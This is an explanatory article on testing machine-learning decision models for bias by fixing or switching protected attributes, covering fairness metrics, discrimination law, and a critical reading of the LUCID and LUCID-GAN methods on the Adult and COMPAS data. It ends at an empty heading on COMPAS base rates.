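# Fixing age, race and other immutable attributes when sampling to test a model for bias

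## Four things a tester can do with a protected attribute

Lenders, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Bias testing checks whether such a model puts people at a disadvantage because of their age, race, sex or a similar attribute. A tester can use records of real people, but these are often confidential, and there may be too few for small groups to support any conclusion. Alternatively, the tester can use a second model to generate loan applications, portraits or letters for invented people, controlling the attribute being tested. The tester can then see how the first model treats these cases, or start from its favourable decisions and look at which invented people received them.

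"Controlling the attribute" can mean four different things, and they can give different results on the same model. A tester can easily do one of them and report the result as if it came from another.

The model under test takes a description of a loan applicant and returns a decision, ŷ, which is 1 if the applicant gets the loan and 0 if not. The generator supplies the descriptions. Each consists of the protected attribute a, such as race, and the remaining features x, such as income, savings and length of credit history.

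The attribute a is usually immutable, meaning that a person cannot change it at will, and usually also protected by discrimination law. Some attributes are only one of these. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* protects age, race and sex, but also religion and marriage, which people do change. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, treat education as immutable alongside age, although discrimination law does not generally protect it.

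### Fixing, switching, freezing, removing

*Fixing* sets a to one value and lets the generator draw the other features, x, from p(x | a), their distribution among people who have attribute a. If members of a group tend to have short credit histories in the generator's training data, so will the invented members of that group. The tester feeds a few thousand of them to the model and counts the approvals. This estimates how often the model approves members of the group, with their typical incomes and histories. *LUCID–GAN* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator for tabular records that allows this. The tester sets "Sex" to "Male", and the generator fills in the rest of the record.

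*Switching* takes a single case and changes a while leaving x unchanged. If the decision changes, the model is using the attribute itself. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool built on this idea. The paper defines software as causally fair with respect to a characteristic if changing that characteristic never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. The degree of discrimination is the fraction of inputs for which the output does change. One advantage of switching is that the tester doesn't need to know the correct decision, because the test only compares two outputs.

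Switching can produce unrealistic cases. Themis draws its inputs from a list of valid values, and a valid combination may not describe any plausible customer of the bank. Galhotra and colleagues accept this limitation, and use the term "apparent discrimination" for what a tester measures on a narrower population such as the bank's own customers. *FlipTest* (2019) instead uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change, to give each member of one group a realistic counterpart in the other. The counterpart may differ in income or history as well as in group, so this is not strictly switching. People have long disputed whether anyone can meaningfully vary race alone while holding the rest of a life constant.

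*Freezing* comes from work on explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led the bank to approve the application. Applicants can't act on advice to be younger, so the search keeps the applicant's own value of a fixed and varies other features. Pawelczyk and colleagues split the features into an immutable part and a free part, train a generator on the distribution of the free part given the immutable part, and search only among the free features. The frozen values still determine which suggestions the generator treats as plausible for this applicant. Freezing shows what this applicant could do, but a tester needs another method to find out whether the model is biased.

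*Removing* means deleting a from the inputs of the model under test, usually by retraining the model without it. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. The tester changes the model and can leave the test cases unchanged. They then check whether the disparity remains, and very often it does. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss unawareness as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", which are ways of predicting the protected attribute from other features. A permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute is called a proxy.

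### Two credit models

A small example shows how much the results of these operations can differ. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 800 applicants in group A and 400 in group B have a long credit history. Model 1 approves everyone with a long history and nobody else. Model 2 approves every applicant with a long history in group A, but only a randomly chosen half of those in group B.

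| What the tester does | Model 1 (history only) | Model 2 (lottery in group B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the group at A: approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Fix the group at B: approval rate | 40% | 20% |
| Switch a long-history applicant from A to B: chance of approval | stays at 100% | falls from 100% to 50% |
| Fix the group and sample approved applicants: share with a long history | 100% in A, 100% in B | 100% in A, 100% in B |

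Fixing the attribute gives a gap of 40 percentage points under Model 1 and 60 points under Model 2. A tester who sees only these gaps cannot tell that Model 1 does not use the group. Galhotra and colleagues describe a similar case in which loan software uses only income and savings, but older applicants still receive more loans because they tend to have more of both.

Switching applicants between groups distinguishes the models. Under Model 1, it changes no decisions. Under Model 2, moving an applicant with a long history from A to B halves their chance of a loan. If all 2,000 applicants are switched under Model 2, we expect 400 members of A to lose their loan and 200 members of B to gain one, so the decision changes for 30% of applicants.

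When a model decides by lottery, the same applicant may get different answers on different days, so a single pair of runs proves little and the tester has to compare probabilities. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) represent a decision rule as a map from people to probability distributions over outcomes. They require that the distance between two people's distributions be no greater than the distance between the two people for the task at hand. One measure of distance between distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a long-history applicant and their double in the other group, Model 2 gives a distance of ½(|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. If credit history is all that matters for the loan, the distance between the two people is zero, so Model 2 violates this requirement, while Model 1 meets it. The hard part, as Dwork and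 colleagues acknowledge, is getting anyone to agree on how similar two people are.

A transport map in the style of *FlipTest* would flag Model 1, even though Model 1 passes the strict switching test. Group A has 800 people with long histories and group B has only 400, so the map has to send 400 of the 800 to counterparts with short histories. Model 1 approves those 400 and rejects their counterparts. These 400 flips reproduce the 40-point gap found by fixing the attribute.

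Removing the group from Model 1 changes nothing, because Model 1 did not use it. Without the group, Model 2 can no longer apply a lottery only to group B. If the new version of Model 2 approves everyone with a long history, it is the same as Model 1, and the approval rates are still 80% and 40%.

If the tester freezes the group, the search can find no change that would guarantee approval for a member of group B who has a long history and lost the lottery under Model 2. The search can change the history, but the history is already as good as it can be. Only changing the group would guarantee approval, and freezing rules that out.

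### Sampling the approved

The phrase "samples with the group fixed" is also ambiguous. It can mean applicants drawn from the group, p(x | a), or *approved* applicants drawn from the group, p(x | a, ŷ = 1). Some bias tests produce the second kind, such as those that build canonical sets, which are collections of generated inputs that all receive a chosen output from the model.

In the example, approved applicants have a long history every time, in both groups and under both models. The samples look identical, and someone who examined only these would conclude that the models treat A and B alike. Bayes' rule shows where the difference went:

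p(x | a, ŷ = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | x, a) · p(x | a) / P(ŷ = 1 | a)

The denominator on the right is the group's approval rate, which fixing was supposed to reveal, but it divides out. For long histories in group B, Model 1 gives 1 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and Model 2 gives 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1. The results match because the lottery halves both the numerator and the denominator. Samples of this kind can therefore show which members of a group are approved, but they can't show how many are.

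Some evidence of the lottery remains in the data. Model 1 rejects 600 members of group B, all with short histories. Model 2 rejects 800, of whom 200 have long histories, so in a sample of its rejected B applicants, one in four would have a history that gets every member of A a loan. Algaba and colleagues compare generated sets for favourable and unfavourable decisions, and warn against interpreting either on its own. Sampling without fixing the group would also help, because members of B make up a third of the people Model 1 approves and a fifth of those Model 2 approves.

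### Two ways to compare groups

Most statistical work on fairness compares groups by some rate, and two rates dominate. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates. Write y = 1 for an applicant who would in fact repay. Then

P(ŷ = 1 | a = A, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = B, y = 1)

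so that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Those who would default do not enter into it.

Both credit models fail demographic parity. They also fail a looser version that Hardt and colleagues mention, which requires the lower approval rate to exceed 80% of the higher one. The ratios are 50% for Model 1 and 25% for Model 2. Equal opportunity also depends on who would repay, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose that everyone with a long history would repay and nobody else would. Model 1 then satisfies equal opportunity because it approves all the good borrowers in each group, while Model 2 fails because it approves all of them in A but only half in B. Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity is that it rules out even a model like Model 1, which makes no mistakes under this supposition.

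Now suppose that 200 of the short-history applicants in group B would also have repaid. Group B then has 600 good borrowers, and Model 1 approves 400 of them. Its true positive rate there drops to 67%, against 100% in group A, even though the model hasn't changed. This matters for tests with synthetic cases because an invented applicant has never taken out a loan. Fixed samples give approval rates directly, but a true positive rate needs an outcome for each person. If the generator supplies those outcomes too, the measured rate depends on what the generator learned about who repays.

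Demographic parity and equal opportunity can give sharply different results on real data. Algaba and colleagues trained a small neural network on UCI Adult, a standard data set drawn from US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network predicted that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, which clearly fails demographic parity. Among people who did earn that much, it was right for 73.0% of the men and 72.3% of the women, which is close to equal opportunity.

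Which of these counts as fair depends on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) follows legal scholars in calling equal opportunity "bias preserving", because it stops a model from adding to the inequality in the labels but takes the labels as given. Neither rate includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites an essay by Arneson that raises a related worry, called stunted ambition, about equality of opportunity.

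Equal rates do not guarantee equal treatment either. Galhotra and colleagues describe software that approves a random 30% of one group and the 30% with the most savings in the other. This satisfies demographic parity exactly, even though the software applies different rules to the two groups. Dwork and colleagues note that a firm could also deliberately pick unqualified members of a group, possibly to make the group look bad. Equal opportunity would catch some of this, but like demographic parity, it depends only on the decision, the group and the true outcome, and ignores all other features. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that most people would judge very differently.

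### Direct and indirect discrimination

The difference between the two credit models closely resembles a distinction in law. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying to everyone a rule that puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. The match is imperfect because, as Algaba and colleagues note, disparate treatment also requires an intention to discriminate.

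Model 2 is a plain case of direct discrimination, and switching exposes it. If A and B are racial groups, the Act offers no general defence of justification. Age is the exception, so if A and B are age groups, the lender may still try to show that the lottery is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Model 1 could only be indirect discrimination. Fixing supplies the first half of that argument by showing the disadvantage. The second half is whether a long credit history is a good enough reason to lend. No sample of applicants can settle that, because it depends on how well history predicts repayment and on what the lender could have used instead.

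Proxies blur this division. Goethals and colleagues cite the classic example of redlining, where lenders use postal codes to stand in for race. Galhotra and colleagues describe how Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery in 2016 excluded minority neighbourhoods without explicitly considering race. A switching test would not have detected this, since changing a recorded race has no effect on a model that infers race from the address. If a model reconstructs the attribute from other features and uses it to make decisions, that is arguably direct discrimination too.

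Credit history is itself a proxy in the example, because two thirds of the applicants with a long history belong to group A, compared with a quarter of those with a short one. Deleting every such feature is rarely practical. Goethals and colleagues point out that in some data sets everything correlates with the protected attribute, and that some correlates are too useful to drop, such as a candidate's field of study, which an employer can hardly ignore just because it correlates with gender.

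In the United States, the legal significance of a gap between groups in lending has recently become uncertain. From 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, withdrew the test in April 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are unlawful only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming a protected group. Age is the only protected attribute that a credit-scoring system may use as a variable, provided that it does not count against the elderly.

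On that reading, Model 1 is lawful for a credit card however large the gap between the groups, but it may not be lawful for a mortgage. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a hostile commentary from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, gives 21 July 2026 as the date the rule took effect. It also notes that claims based on effects survive under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015, and under the laws of several states. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

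## LUCID: generating the inputs a model prefers

A gap in approval rates shows that a model favours one group, but not how it does so. *LUCID* (Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues, 2022) proposed reversing the test that feeds applicants to a model and compares its decisions. The tester picks a decision, such as granting a loan, and searches for inputs that get this decision with near certainty. If most of these invented people are men, the model may favour men.

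LUCID stands for "Locating Unfairness through Canonical Inverse Design". Its search produces a set of inputs called the canonical set. The paper describes these as inputs the model "desires" or "prefers", which means only that the model gives them a high score.

The researchers, most of them at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, presented a short version, *Exposing Algorithmic Bias through Inverse Design* (2022), at a workshop in Baltimore. The full paper followed that August and appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in June 2023. A month later, the same five researchers presented a second method, LUCID–GAN, at a conference in Lisbon.

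Mazijn and colleagues had several complaints about comparing outputs. People disagree about which rate should be equal, and the rates conflict with each other. Their example is COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. The tool's defenders replied that among defendants marked as high risk, Black people were no less likely to reoffend than white people. Both statements can be true. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites proofs that equal error rates are incompatible with equal predictive value, which is the share of predictions of a given kind that turn out right. Mazijn and colleagues add that the only exceptions are very special cases.

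The LUCID paper also objects that the measured rates depend on the benchmark data, and that testers usually check a short list of protected attributes and can miss bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know why, and a table of approval rates doesn't show the reason.

Both methods were tried out on the same two data sets.

For Adult, the good outcome is a prediction that the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues trace the data set to a 1994 survey, and note that it has appeared in hundreds of papers and that its quirks limit how far results on it apply elsewhere. The COMPAS data set records defendants' age, sex, race, charge and prior offences, among other details. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The good outcome is a prediction that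 they won't, since the defendant could then go free on bail.

### Gradient descent on the applicant

A neural network normally learns by gradient descent. The training program measures the error on known cases, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. LUCID instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

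Image researchers had already used this technique. Google's DeepDream (2015) adjusted pictures until a network classified them confidently as, say, dogs, which produced images crowded with canine legs, ears and noses. Unlike one of these pictures, a single invented applicant is uninformative because so much of the record is left over from its random starting point, so Mazijn and colleagues generate 1,000 applicants and study the distribution.

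LUCID starts its search from numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each numerical feature, such as age, is one number on a fixed scale, and each categorical feature has one number per category, so "sex" has two. The starting set therefore contains about as many women as men, and similar numbers of each race, whatever the training data looked like.

The program then feeds each record X to the model, which returns a probability p of the good outcome. With cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classifiers, each step comes to

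X ← X + α(1 − p)∇z(X)

where z = log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of the good outcome, ∇z is the direction in which z rises fastest, and α is the step size. Mazijn and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 and take 200 steps. The factor (1 − p) makes the steps smaller as the model approaches certainty. At the end, the program turns each categorical feature back into a single category by setting its largest number to 1 and the others to 0.

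Finally, the tester compares the finished set with the starting set. If the model ignores sex, the gradient of z with respect to sex is zero, and the set stays evenly split between men and women. This holds even if women in the real population earn less or have shorter credit histories, because the starting records contain no such correlations. In this respect, LUCID is more like switching an attribute than fixing it.

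The method needs a model with a usable gradient. The output of Model 1 from the credit example jumps from 0 to 1 at a certain length of history and is flat everywhere else, so the method would never adjust an invented applicant with a short history. Decision trees have the same problem, and Algaba and colleagues regard this as a serious gap because tree-based models work very well on tabular data. The tester also needs the model's internals to calculate the gradient, and a lender may not want to hand them over.

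### A widower listed as a wife

Nothing in this procedure keeps the invented people realistic. The *LUCID PyTorch* example in the documentation for canonical_sets, the group's software, starts with an 88-year-old widower whom the model gives a 5% chance of earning over $50,000. After 200 steps, the chance is 99.5%. He is now 97 and in the armed forces, with an education level of 18 on a scale that stops at 16, and his relationship category is "Wife". Mazijn and colleagues deliberately let numerical features go beyond their real limits, because the distance a feature moves shows how strongly the model responds to it.

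Converting the categories back to valid values also changes the scores. The widower's score drops from 99.5% to 82.5%. Another record in the same example, a woman listed as a husband, drops from 99.6% to 47.5%, so the model would no longer predict a high income for her.

This last step can also hide a bias. Suppose a lending model calculates z = 4h − 2 + ½A − ½B, where h is credit history length on a scale from 0 to 1, and A and B are the two numbers that encode the group. For applicants with the same history, the odds of approval are about 2.7 times as high in group A as in group B. But history has a much larger effect, so gradient descent mostly lengthens the history, and approval is nearly certain before A and B have changed much.

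The result for the same model then depends on how the search begins. Mazijn and colleagues mention that the search can start with clean categories, with a 1 for the applicant's own group and a 0 for the other. No member of B then turns into a member of A within 200 steps, so the canonical set is still half A and half B, and the tester sees no preference. If A and B start as random numbers between 0 and 1, about 79% of the set ends up in A.

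An even spread in a canonical set is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute. Of the four records the documentation prints in full, the search changes the relationship category in three and never changes race or sex.

### LUCID's results on Adult and COMPAS

On the Adult dataset, race stayed evenly distributed in the canonical set, but sex, marital status and relationship did not. Age, education and working hours all rose. Mazijn and colleagues contrast the race result with the network's approval rates, which seem to differ widely between racial groups, and conclude that canonical sets can reveal something different from output measures.

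The contrast rests on what looks like a copying error. The five approval rates listed for racial groups also appear in the list for relationships, and the true positive rates match too. For example, the approval rate is 47.7% for both White people and wives, and 38.6% for both American Indians and husbands. White people make up a large majority of the Adult dataset, and the network approved only 24.7% of men and 8.0% of women, so the figure for White people can't be right. The workshop version contains the same row.

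On COMPAS, the canonical set tilted towards women and Asian people, which Mazijn and colleagues describe as broadly in line with the approval rates. But the rates they report cannot all describe the same model and the same defendants. The rates by sex are 76.8% for men and 90.8% for women, which put the overall rate above 76%. The rates by race are 45.3% for African Americans, 75.6% for Caucasians and 75.0% for Hispanics, and because these three groups make up most of the data, the overall rate would have to be below 76%. The paper's comparisons therefore provide little evidence about whether LUCID agrees with output measures.

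### LUCID–GAN: learning what approved people look like

LUCID–GAN replaces the search with a generator that learns from real records. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, made up of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces synthetic records, and the critic scores records to separate real ones from synthetic ones. Algaba and colleagues adapted LUCID–GAN from CTGAN, an existing design for tables.

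The generator takes three inputs:

- **Noise:** a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, 128 of them by default in the canonical_sets code, which makes each record different.
- **A prediction:** the probability that the model under test gave to a real record.
- **A mask:** a row of zeros with a single 1, which names one category of one feature, such as "Male".

To build a mask during training, the program picks a categorical feature at random and then one of its categories. It picks rare categories more often than they occur in the data, so that the generator trains on them enough. It then finds a real record in that category and uses the prediction for that record, so that the mask and the prediction match.

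The critic receives the mask and the prediction with each record, so a realistic record can still get a low score, for example if it describes a typical low earner but has a prediction of 0.99. The critic also scores records in packs of ten. If the generator keeps producing the same realistic record, the pack doesn't resemble ten real records.

Apart from a penalty term, the two losses are

critic's loss = average score of synthetic records − average score of real records

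generator's loss = −average score of synthetic records + reconstruction loss

Training the critic widens the gap between the two averages, and training the generator narrows it. The penalty stops the critic's scores from changing too sharply between similar records. With that restriction, the largest possible gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the synthetic records would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. This distance comes from optimal transport, which *FlipTest* also uses. The reconstruction loss is a cross-entropy on the one feature specified in the mask. It penalises the generator for producing a woman's record when the mask specifies "Male".

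After training, the tester sets the prediction to 1 to generate a positive set and to 0 to generate a negative set. The tester can also use the mask to fix a category such as sex. Fixing a category didn't work at first in CTGAN, the software the group built on. In the bug report *Conditional sampling and cross-entropy loss*, Andres Algaba describes asking CTGAN for men and getting hardly more of them than without the request, although the reconstruction loss had fallen almost to zero during training. He traced the problem partly to the generator still running in training mode when it produced samples. LUCID–GAN's code switches that mode off.

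When the tester fixes no category, the code leaves the mask blank by default, even though the generator was trained only on masks that specified a category. An option in the code draws masks from the real data instead.

LUCID–GAN needs only records and the model's predictions for them, so it works on decision trees and on models whose internals are secret. The people it generates are also much more plausible. On the Adult dataset, their education levels cluster at 9 (high-school graduate), 13 (bachelor's degree) and 14 (master's degree), as real people's do.

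### The direct-discrimination experiment

Algaba and colleagues trained one neural network on each data set, with race and sex among the inputs. The networks were 83.9% accurate on Adult and 64.0% accurate on COMPAS, which is typical for these data sets. The researchers then trained LUCID–GAN on the test records and the networks' predictions, and used it to generate 1,000 people for each outcome. Training LUCID–GAN took minutes on an ordinary computer. They also calculated approval rates and true positive rates from the same test records.

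| Data set | Group | Approval rate | True positive rate, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 31.0% | 73.0% |
| Adult | Women | 11.3% | 72.3% |
| Adult | White | 26.0% | 73.2% |
| Adult | Black | 11.9% | 64.9% |
| Adult | Husbands | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| Adult | Wives | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| COMPAS | Men | 53.6% | 39.4% |
| COMPAS | Women | 62.7% | 38.9% |
| COMPAS | African American | 49.2% | 37.6% |
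| COMPAS | Caucasian | 61.9% | 41.9% |

The near-equal true positive rates for men and women on Adult depend partly on the particular network trained. In the earlier LUCID experiment, also on Adult, the rates were 60.0% for men and 54.6% for women.

Algaba and colleagues also conclude that the COMPAS network gives men and women equal opportunity, but the figures in the last column can't be true positive rates. Accuracy equals 1 − r − π(1 − 2t), where r is the approval rate, t the true positive rate and π the share of people who did not reoffend. With the reported figures, accuracy could not exceed 46.4% for men or 37.3% for women, but the network achieved 64.0%. The column may show the share of reoffenders whom the network expected not to reoffend, which would roughly fit that accuracy.

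The canonical sets for Adult show a strong association between the good outcome and the combination of "Male", "Married" and "Husband". Algaba and colleagues think this clustering may mean that some of these features could serve as proxies for others. A table of approval rates for one attribute at a time wouldn't show this clustering. Algaba and colleagues compare the two sets by eye, using bar charts, and suggest a distance measure for data with too many features to plot. The comparison doesn't show how much retraining the generator would change the bars.

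The two approaches seem to disagree about husbands and wives. Wives have a slightly higher approval rate, but the canonical sets suggest a strong preference for husbands. The Adult dataset contains many more husbands than wives, so husbands can dominate the positive set without a higher approval rate.

### What the generator gives up

Algaba and colleagues call this experiment a test for direct discrimination because the networks receive race and sex as inputs. But LUCID–GAN's samples don't show whether a network uses them. Model 1 in the credit example doesn't use the group, but members of A are more common among the people it approves than among those it rejects. A well-trained LUCID–GAN would reproduce that difference, while LUCID applied to a smooth version of Model 1 would leave the groups evenly split.

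The difference arises because LUCID–GAN learns which features go together among real people. Its positive set therefore includes everything that approved applicants have in common, whether or not the model responds to it. LUCID's starting records have no such correlations, so it produces records of men listed as wives, but it can also separate the group from the credit history. Algaba and colleagues present LUCID–GAN as a repair of LUCID, and for tree-based models it is. However, I would not treat its output as evidence about a model's "internal logic", as they describe it.

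 That phrase fits LUCID better.

The strongest argument for LUCID is that a tester need not choose a fairness measure, or even a protected attribute, in advance. The generated sets cover every feature at once, so they can reveal patterns the tester did not expect. Someone still has to decide afterwards which differences are unfair, and Algaba and colleagues say only that the sets "suggest potential sources of discrimination".

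They also stress that neither method requires the training data, which companies often keep private. LUCID needs no records of real people, but LUCID–GAN needs a set that includes the model's predictions and any protected attribute the tester wants to examine. Algaba and colleagues criticise output measures because they depend on a benchmark that may be skewed. However, their generator learns from the same test records they use to calculate those measures, so a skew in the records affects both.

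LUCID has had little visible uptake. The Brussels university's page for *LUCID* (2023) showed one citation in Scopus in March 2026. Criticism of the wider field is easier to find. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examines researchers' claims about how explaining a model helps make it fair, and sorts them into seven types.

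## Fixing sex in LUCID-GAN's samples, and why base rates matter

A model can approve men and women at similar rates, and Black and White applicants at similar rates, and still reject most Black women. This is usually called intersectional discrimination. Testers can look for it by comparing approval rates for every combination of attributes, but some combinations contain very few people. Algaba and colleagues suggest using LUCID-GAN in such cases, because a tester can fix sex in its mask and generate as many men or women as they like.

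They tried this on the networks from the direct-discrimination experiment. They set the prediction to 1, generated 1,000 men and 1,000 women for each data set, and counted how many belonged to each race. They then repeated this with a second category also fixed, "Married" on Adult and "> 45" on COMPAS. The paper presents the results as heat maps, with a column for each sex and a row for each race.

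| Data set and fixed values | Race | Male positive set | Female positive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | White | 98% | 93% |
| Adult, sex | Black | 0% | 3% |
| Adult, sex and "Married" | White | 99% | 100% |
| COMPAS, sex | African-American | 50% | 33% |
| COMPAS, sex | Caucasian | 38% | 34% |
| COMPAS, sex | Hispanic | 6% | 19% |
| COMPAS, sex and "> 45" | African-American | 29% | 24% |
| COMPAS, sex and "> 45" | Caucasian | 65% | 60% |

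Algaba and colleagues see possible discrimination against White women in the Adult figures, and say it "entirely disappears" among married people. On COMPAS they see "indications of bias toward women" who are Caucasian or African-American. They probably mean bias against these women, since their shares are lower than the men's. Yet the network gives the good outcome to 62.7% of women and only 53.6% of men. They note that among people over 45, far more of the good outcomes go to Caucasians than to African-Americans or Hispanics.

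### What a cell measures

The caption describes the cells as the percentage of men and women in each racial category who receive a positive output. That can't be right. The network gives the good outcome to 31.0% of men, so it can't be giving it to 98% of White men, who are the large majority. Each column also adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, which approval rates would have no reason to do. A cell is the share of *approved* men, or approved women, who belong to a race. Bayes' rule connects this to the approval rate, as it did for the credit models:

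P(race | sex, ŷ = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | race, sex) · P(race | sex) / P(ŷ = 1 | sex)

The first factor on the right is the approval rate for the combination of race and sex, which is what a tester wants to know. The second is the base rate, which is how common the race is among men or women before any decision.

Suppose a model ignored race but approved 40% of men and 4% of women. The first factor and the denominator would cancel, and each column would repeat the base rates. The heat map would not show that the model approved men at ten times the rate of women. If White people were more common among the men in the data than among the women, the map would still show a difference between White men and White women.

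*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the number of people of each sex, race and income level in Adult's 45,222 complete records. White people make up 88.5% of the men and 80.9% of the women, a gap of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 5 points in the heat map. Among people who actually earn over $50,000, White people make up 91.7% of the men and 87.2% of the women, a gap of 4.5 points.

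Percentage points make this explanation look stronger than it is, though, because the heat map's shares are so close to 100% that there is little room for a gap. Odds are a better scale. In the data, White men outnumber other men by 7.7 to 1 and White women outnumber other women by 4.2 to 1, so the male odds are 1.8 times the female odds. In the positive sets, the odds are about 49 to 1 for men and 13 to 1 for women, a ratio of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, base rates explain a little under half of the difference. Because the paper rounds its shares to whole percentages, the true figure could be between about 35% and 60%.

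The other half is a difference in how much race matters within each sex. Taken at face value, the samples imply that White men are about six times as likely as other men to be in the positive group, and White women about three times as likely as other women. Both ratios compare people of the same sex, so neither compares White women with White men.

Both numbers also look too large. In the recorded incomes, White men are 1.4 times as likely as other men to earn over $50,000, and White women 1.6 times as likely as other women. Black men make up 4.3% of the men who earn that much, yet the male positive set contains almost none. The network may rarely be certain about Black men, or the generator may have failed to learn about them. An overall measure of realism wouldn't show which. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a single distance between real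 and synthetic data can't distinguish a generator that covers everyone from one that only renders the majority well.

Reading the cells as treatment would also imply discrimination against Black men, because the shares in the row for Black people are 0% for men and 3% for women. Some row has to be higher for women, because each column must add up to 100%. In the recorded incomes, 19.0% of Black men and 6.0% of Black women earn over $50,000, so a network that learned from these records would be unlikely to prefer Black women.

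The ordinary approval rates show that the network still treats White women worse than White men, if the test records have roughly the same racial make-up as the whole data set. The network approves 11.3% of women, and about 81% of women are White, so it can't approve more than 14% of White women. It approves 31.0% of men, so even if it approved every man who isn't White, it would have to approve at least 22% of White men.

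The network approves 45.6% of husbands and 47.0% of wives, so Algaba and colleagues may be right about marriage too. But the heat map for married people would look the same if the network approved every married man and one in ten married women, as long as it ignored race. Fixing "Married" also changes the base rates to the race shares among married men and married women. If wives are more often White than other women, the female column rises even when the network treats everyone the same.

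### Dividing by the negative set

A tester can remove the base rates by generating a negative set as well, with the prediction at 0, and dividing each race's share of the positive set by its share of the negative set:

P(race | sex, ŷ = 1) / P(race | sex, ŷ = 0) = odds of approval for that race and sex × P(ŷ = 0 | sex) / P(ŷ = 1 | sex)

The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the rejection rate. P(race | sex) appears in both shares and cancels. The last factor doesn't depend on race, so within one sex the ratios rank the races correctly and give their relative odds exactly. The recorded incomes in Adult give the true odds, so they can serve as a check.

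| Group | Share of those over $50,000 | Share of the rest | Ratio | True odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 91.7% | 87.0% | 1.05 | 0.479 |
| Black men | 4.3% | 8.3% | 0.52 | 0.235 |
| White women | 87.2% | 80.1% | 1.09 | 0.140 |
| Black women | 7.5% | 15.0% | 0.50 | 0.064 |

Among men, the ratio for White people is 2.0 times the ratio for Black people, and the true odds differ by the same factor. Among women, both figures are 2.2. The ratios can't be used on their own to compare men with women. White women have a slightly higher ratio than White men, although White men's odds of a high income are 3.4 times those of White women. The tester has to multiply each ratio by the odds of approval for that sex, which for the Adult network are 0.45 for men and 0.13 for women. Those odds come from the approval rates, the kind of output measure that LUCID was meant to complement.

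The intersectional heat maps show only positive sets, although the paper warns against reading either set alone. Even with both sets, the equations would not fit exactly, because they treat the positive set as a sample of everyone the network approves, while LUCID-GAN's positive set consists of people with a predicted probability of 1. Someone with a probability of 0.6 is also approved, and may look quite different. On COMPAS, where the network is right only 64% of the time, near-certain predictions are probably rare, so the generator may be describing people who hardly appeared in its training data. According to the canonical_sets documentation, a tester can supply a separate prediction for each record. Supplying the real predictions for approved women would give a set much closer to the one in Bayes' rule.

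### Husbands and wives

The same arithmetic helps explain why the canonical sets in the direct-discrimination experiment seemed to favour husbands, even though the network approves wives slightly more often.

Suppose that 40% of the records describe husbands and 5% describe wives, roughly as in Adult, and that the network approves about 24.6% of all records. With the approval rates above, husbands would make up 74% of the approved and 29% of the rejected, while wives would make up 9.6% of the approved and 3.5% of the rejected. On a bar chart, the bar for husbands would be 45 points higher among the approved than among the rejected, and the bar for wives would be 6 points higher. But the ratio of the approved share to the rejected share is 2.6 for husbands and 2.7 for wives, which are about as close as their approval rates.

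So a tester can look at both sets, as the paper advises, and still be misled by judging the distance between the bars. But part of the disagreement could be real, because the network might be nearly certain about husbands more often than about wives, even though it approves husbands slightly less often. The ratio of the two sets would show that difference, but approval rates would not.

### Base rates on COMPAS

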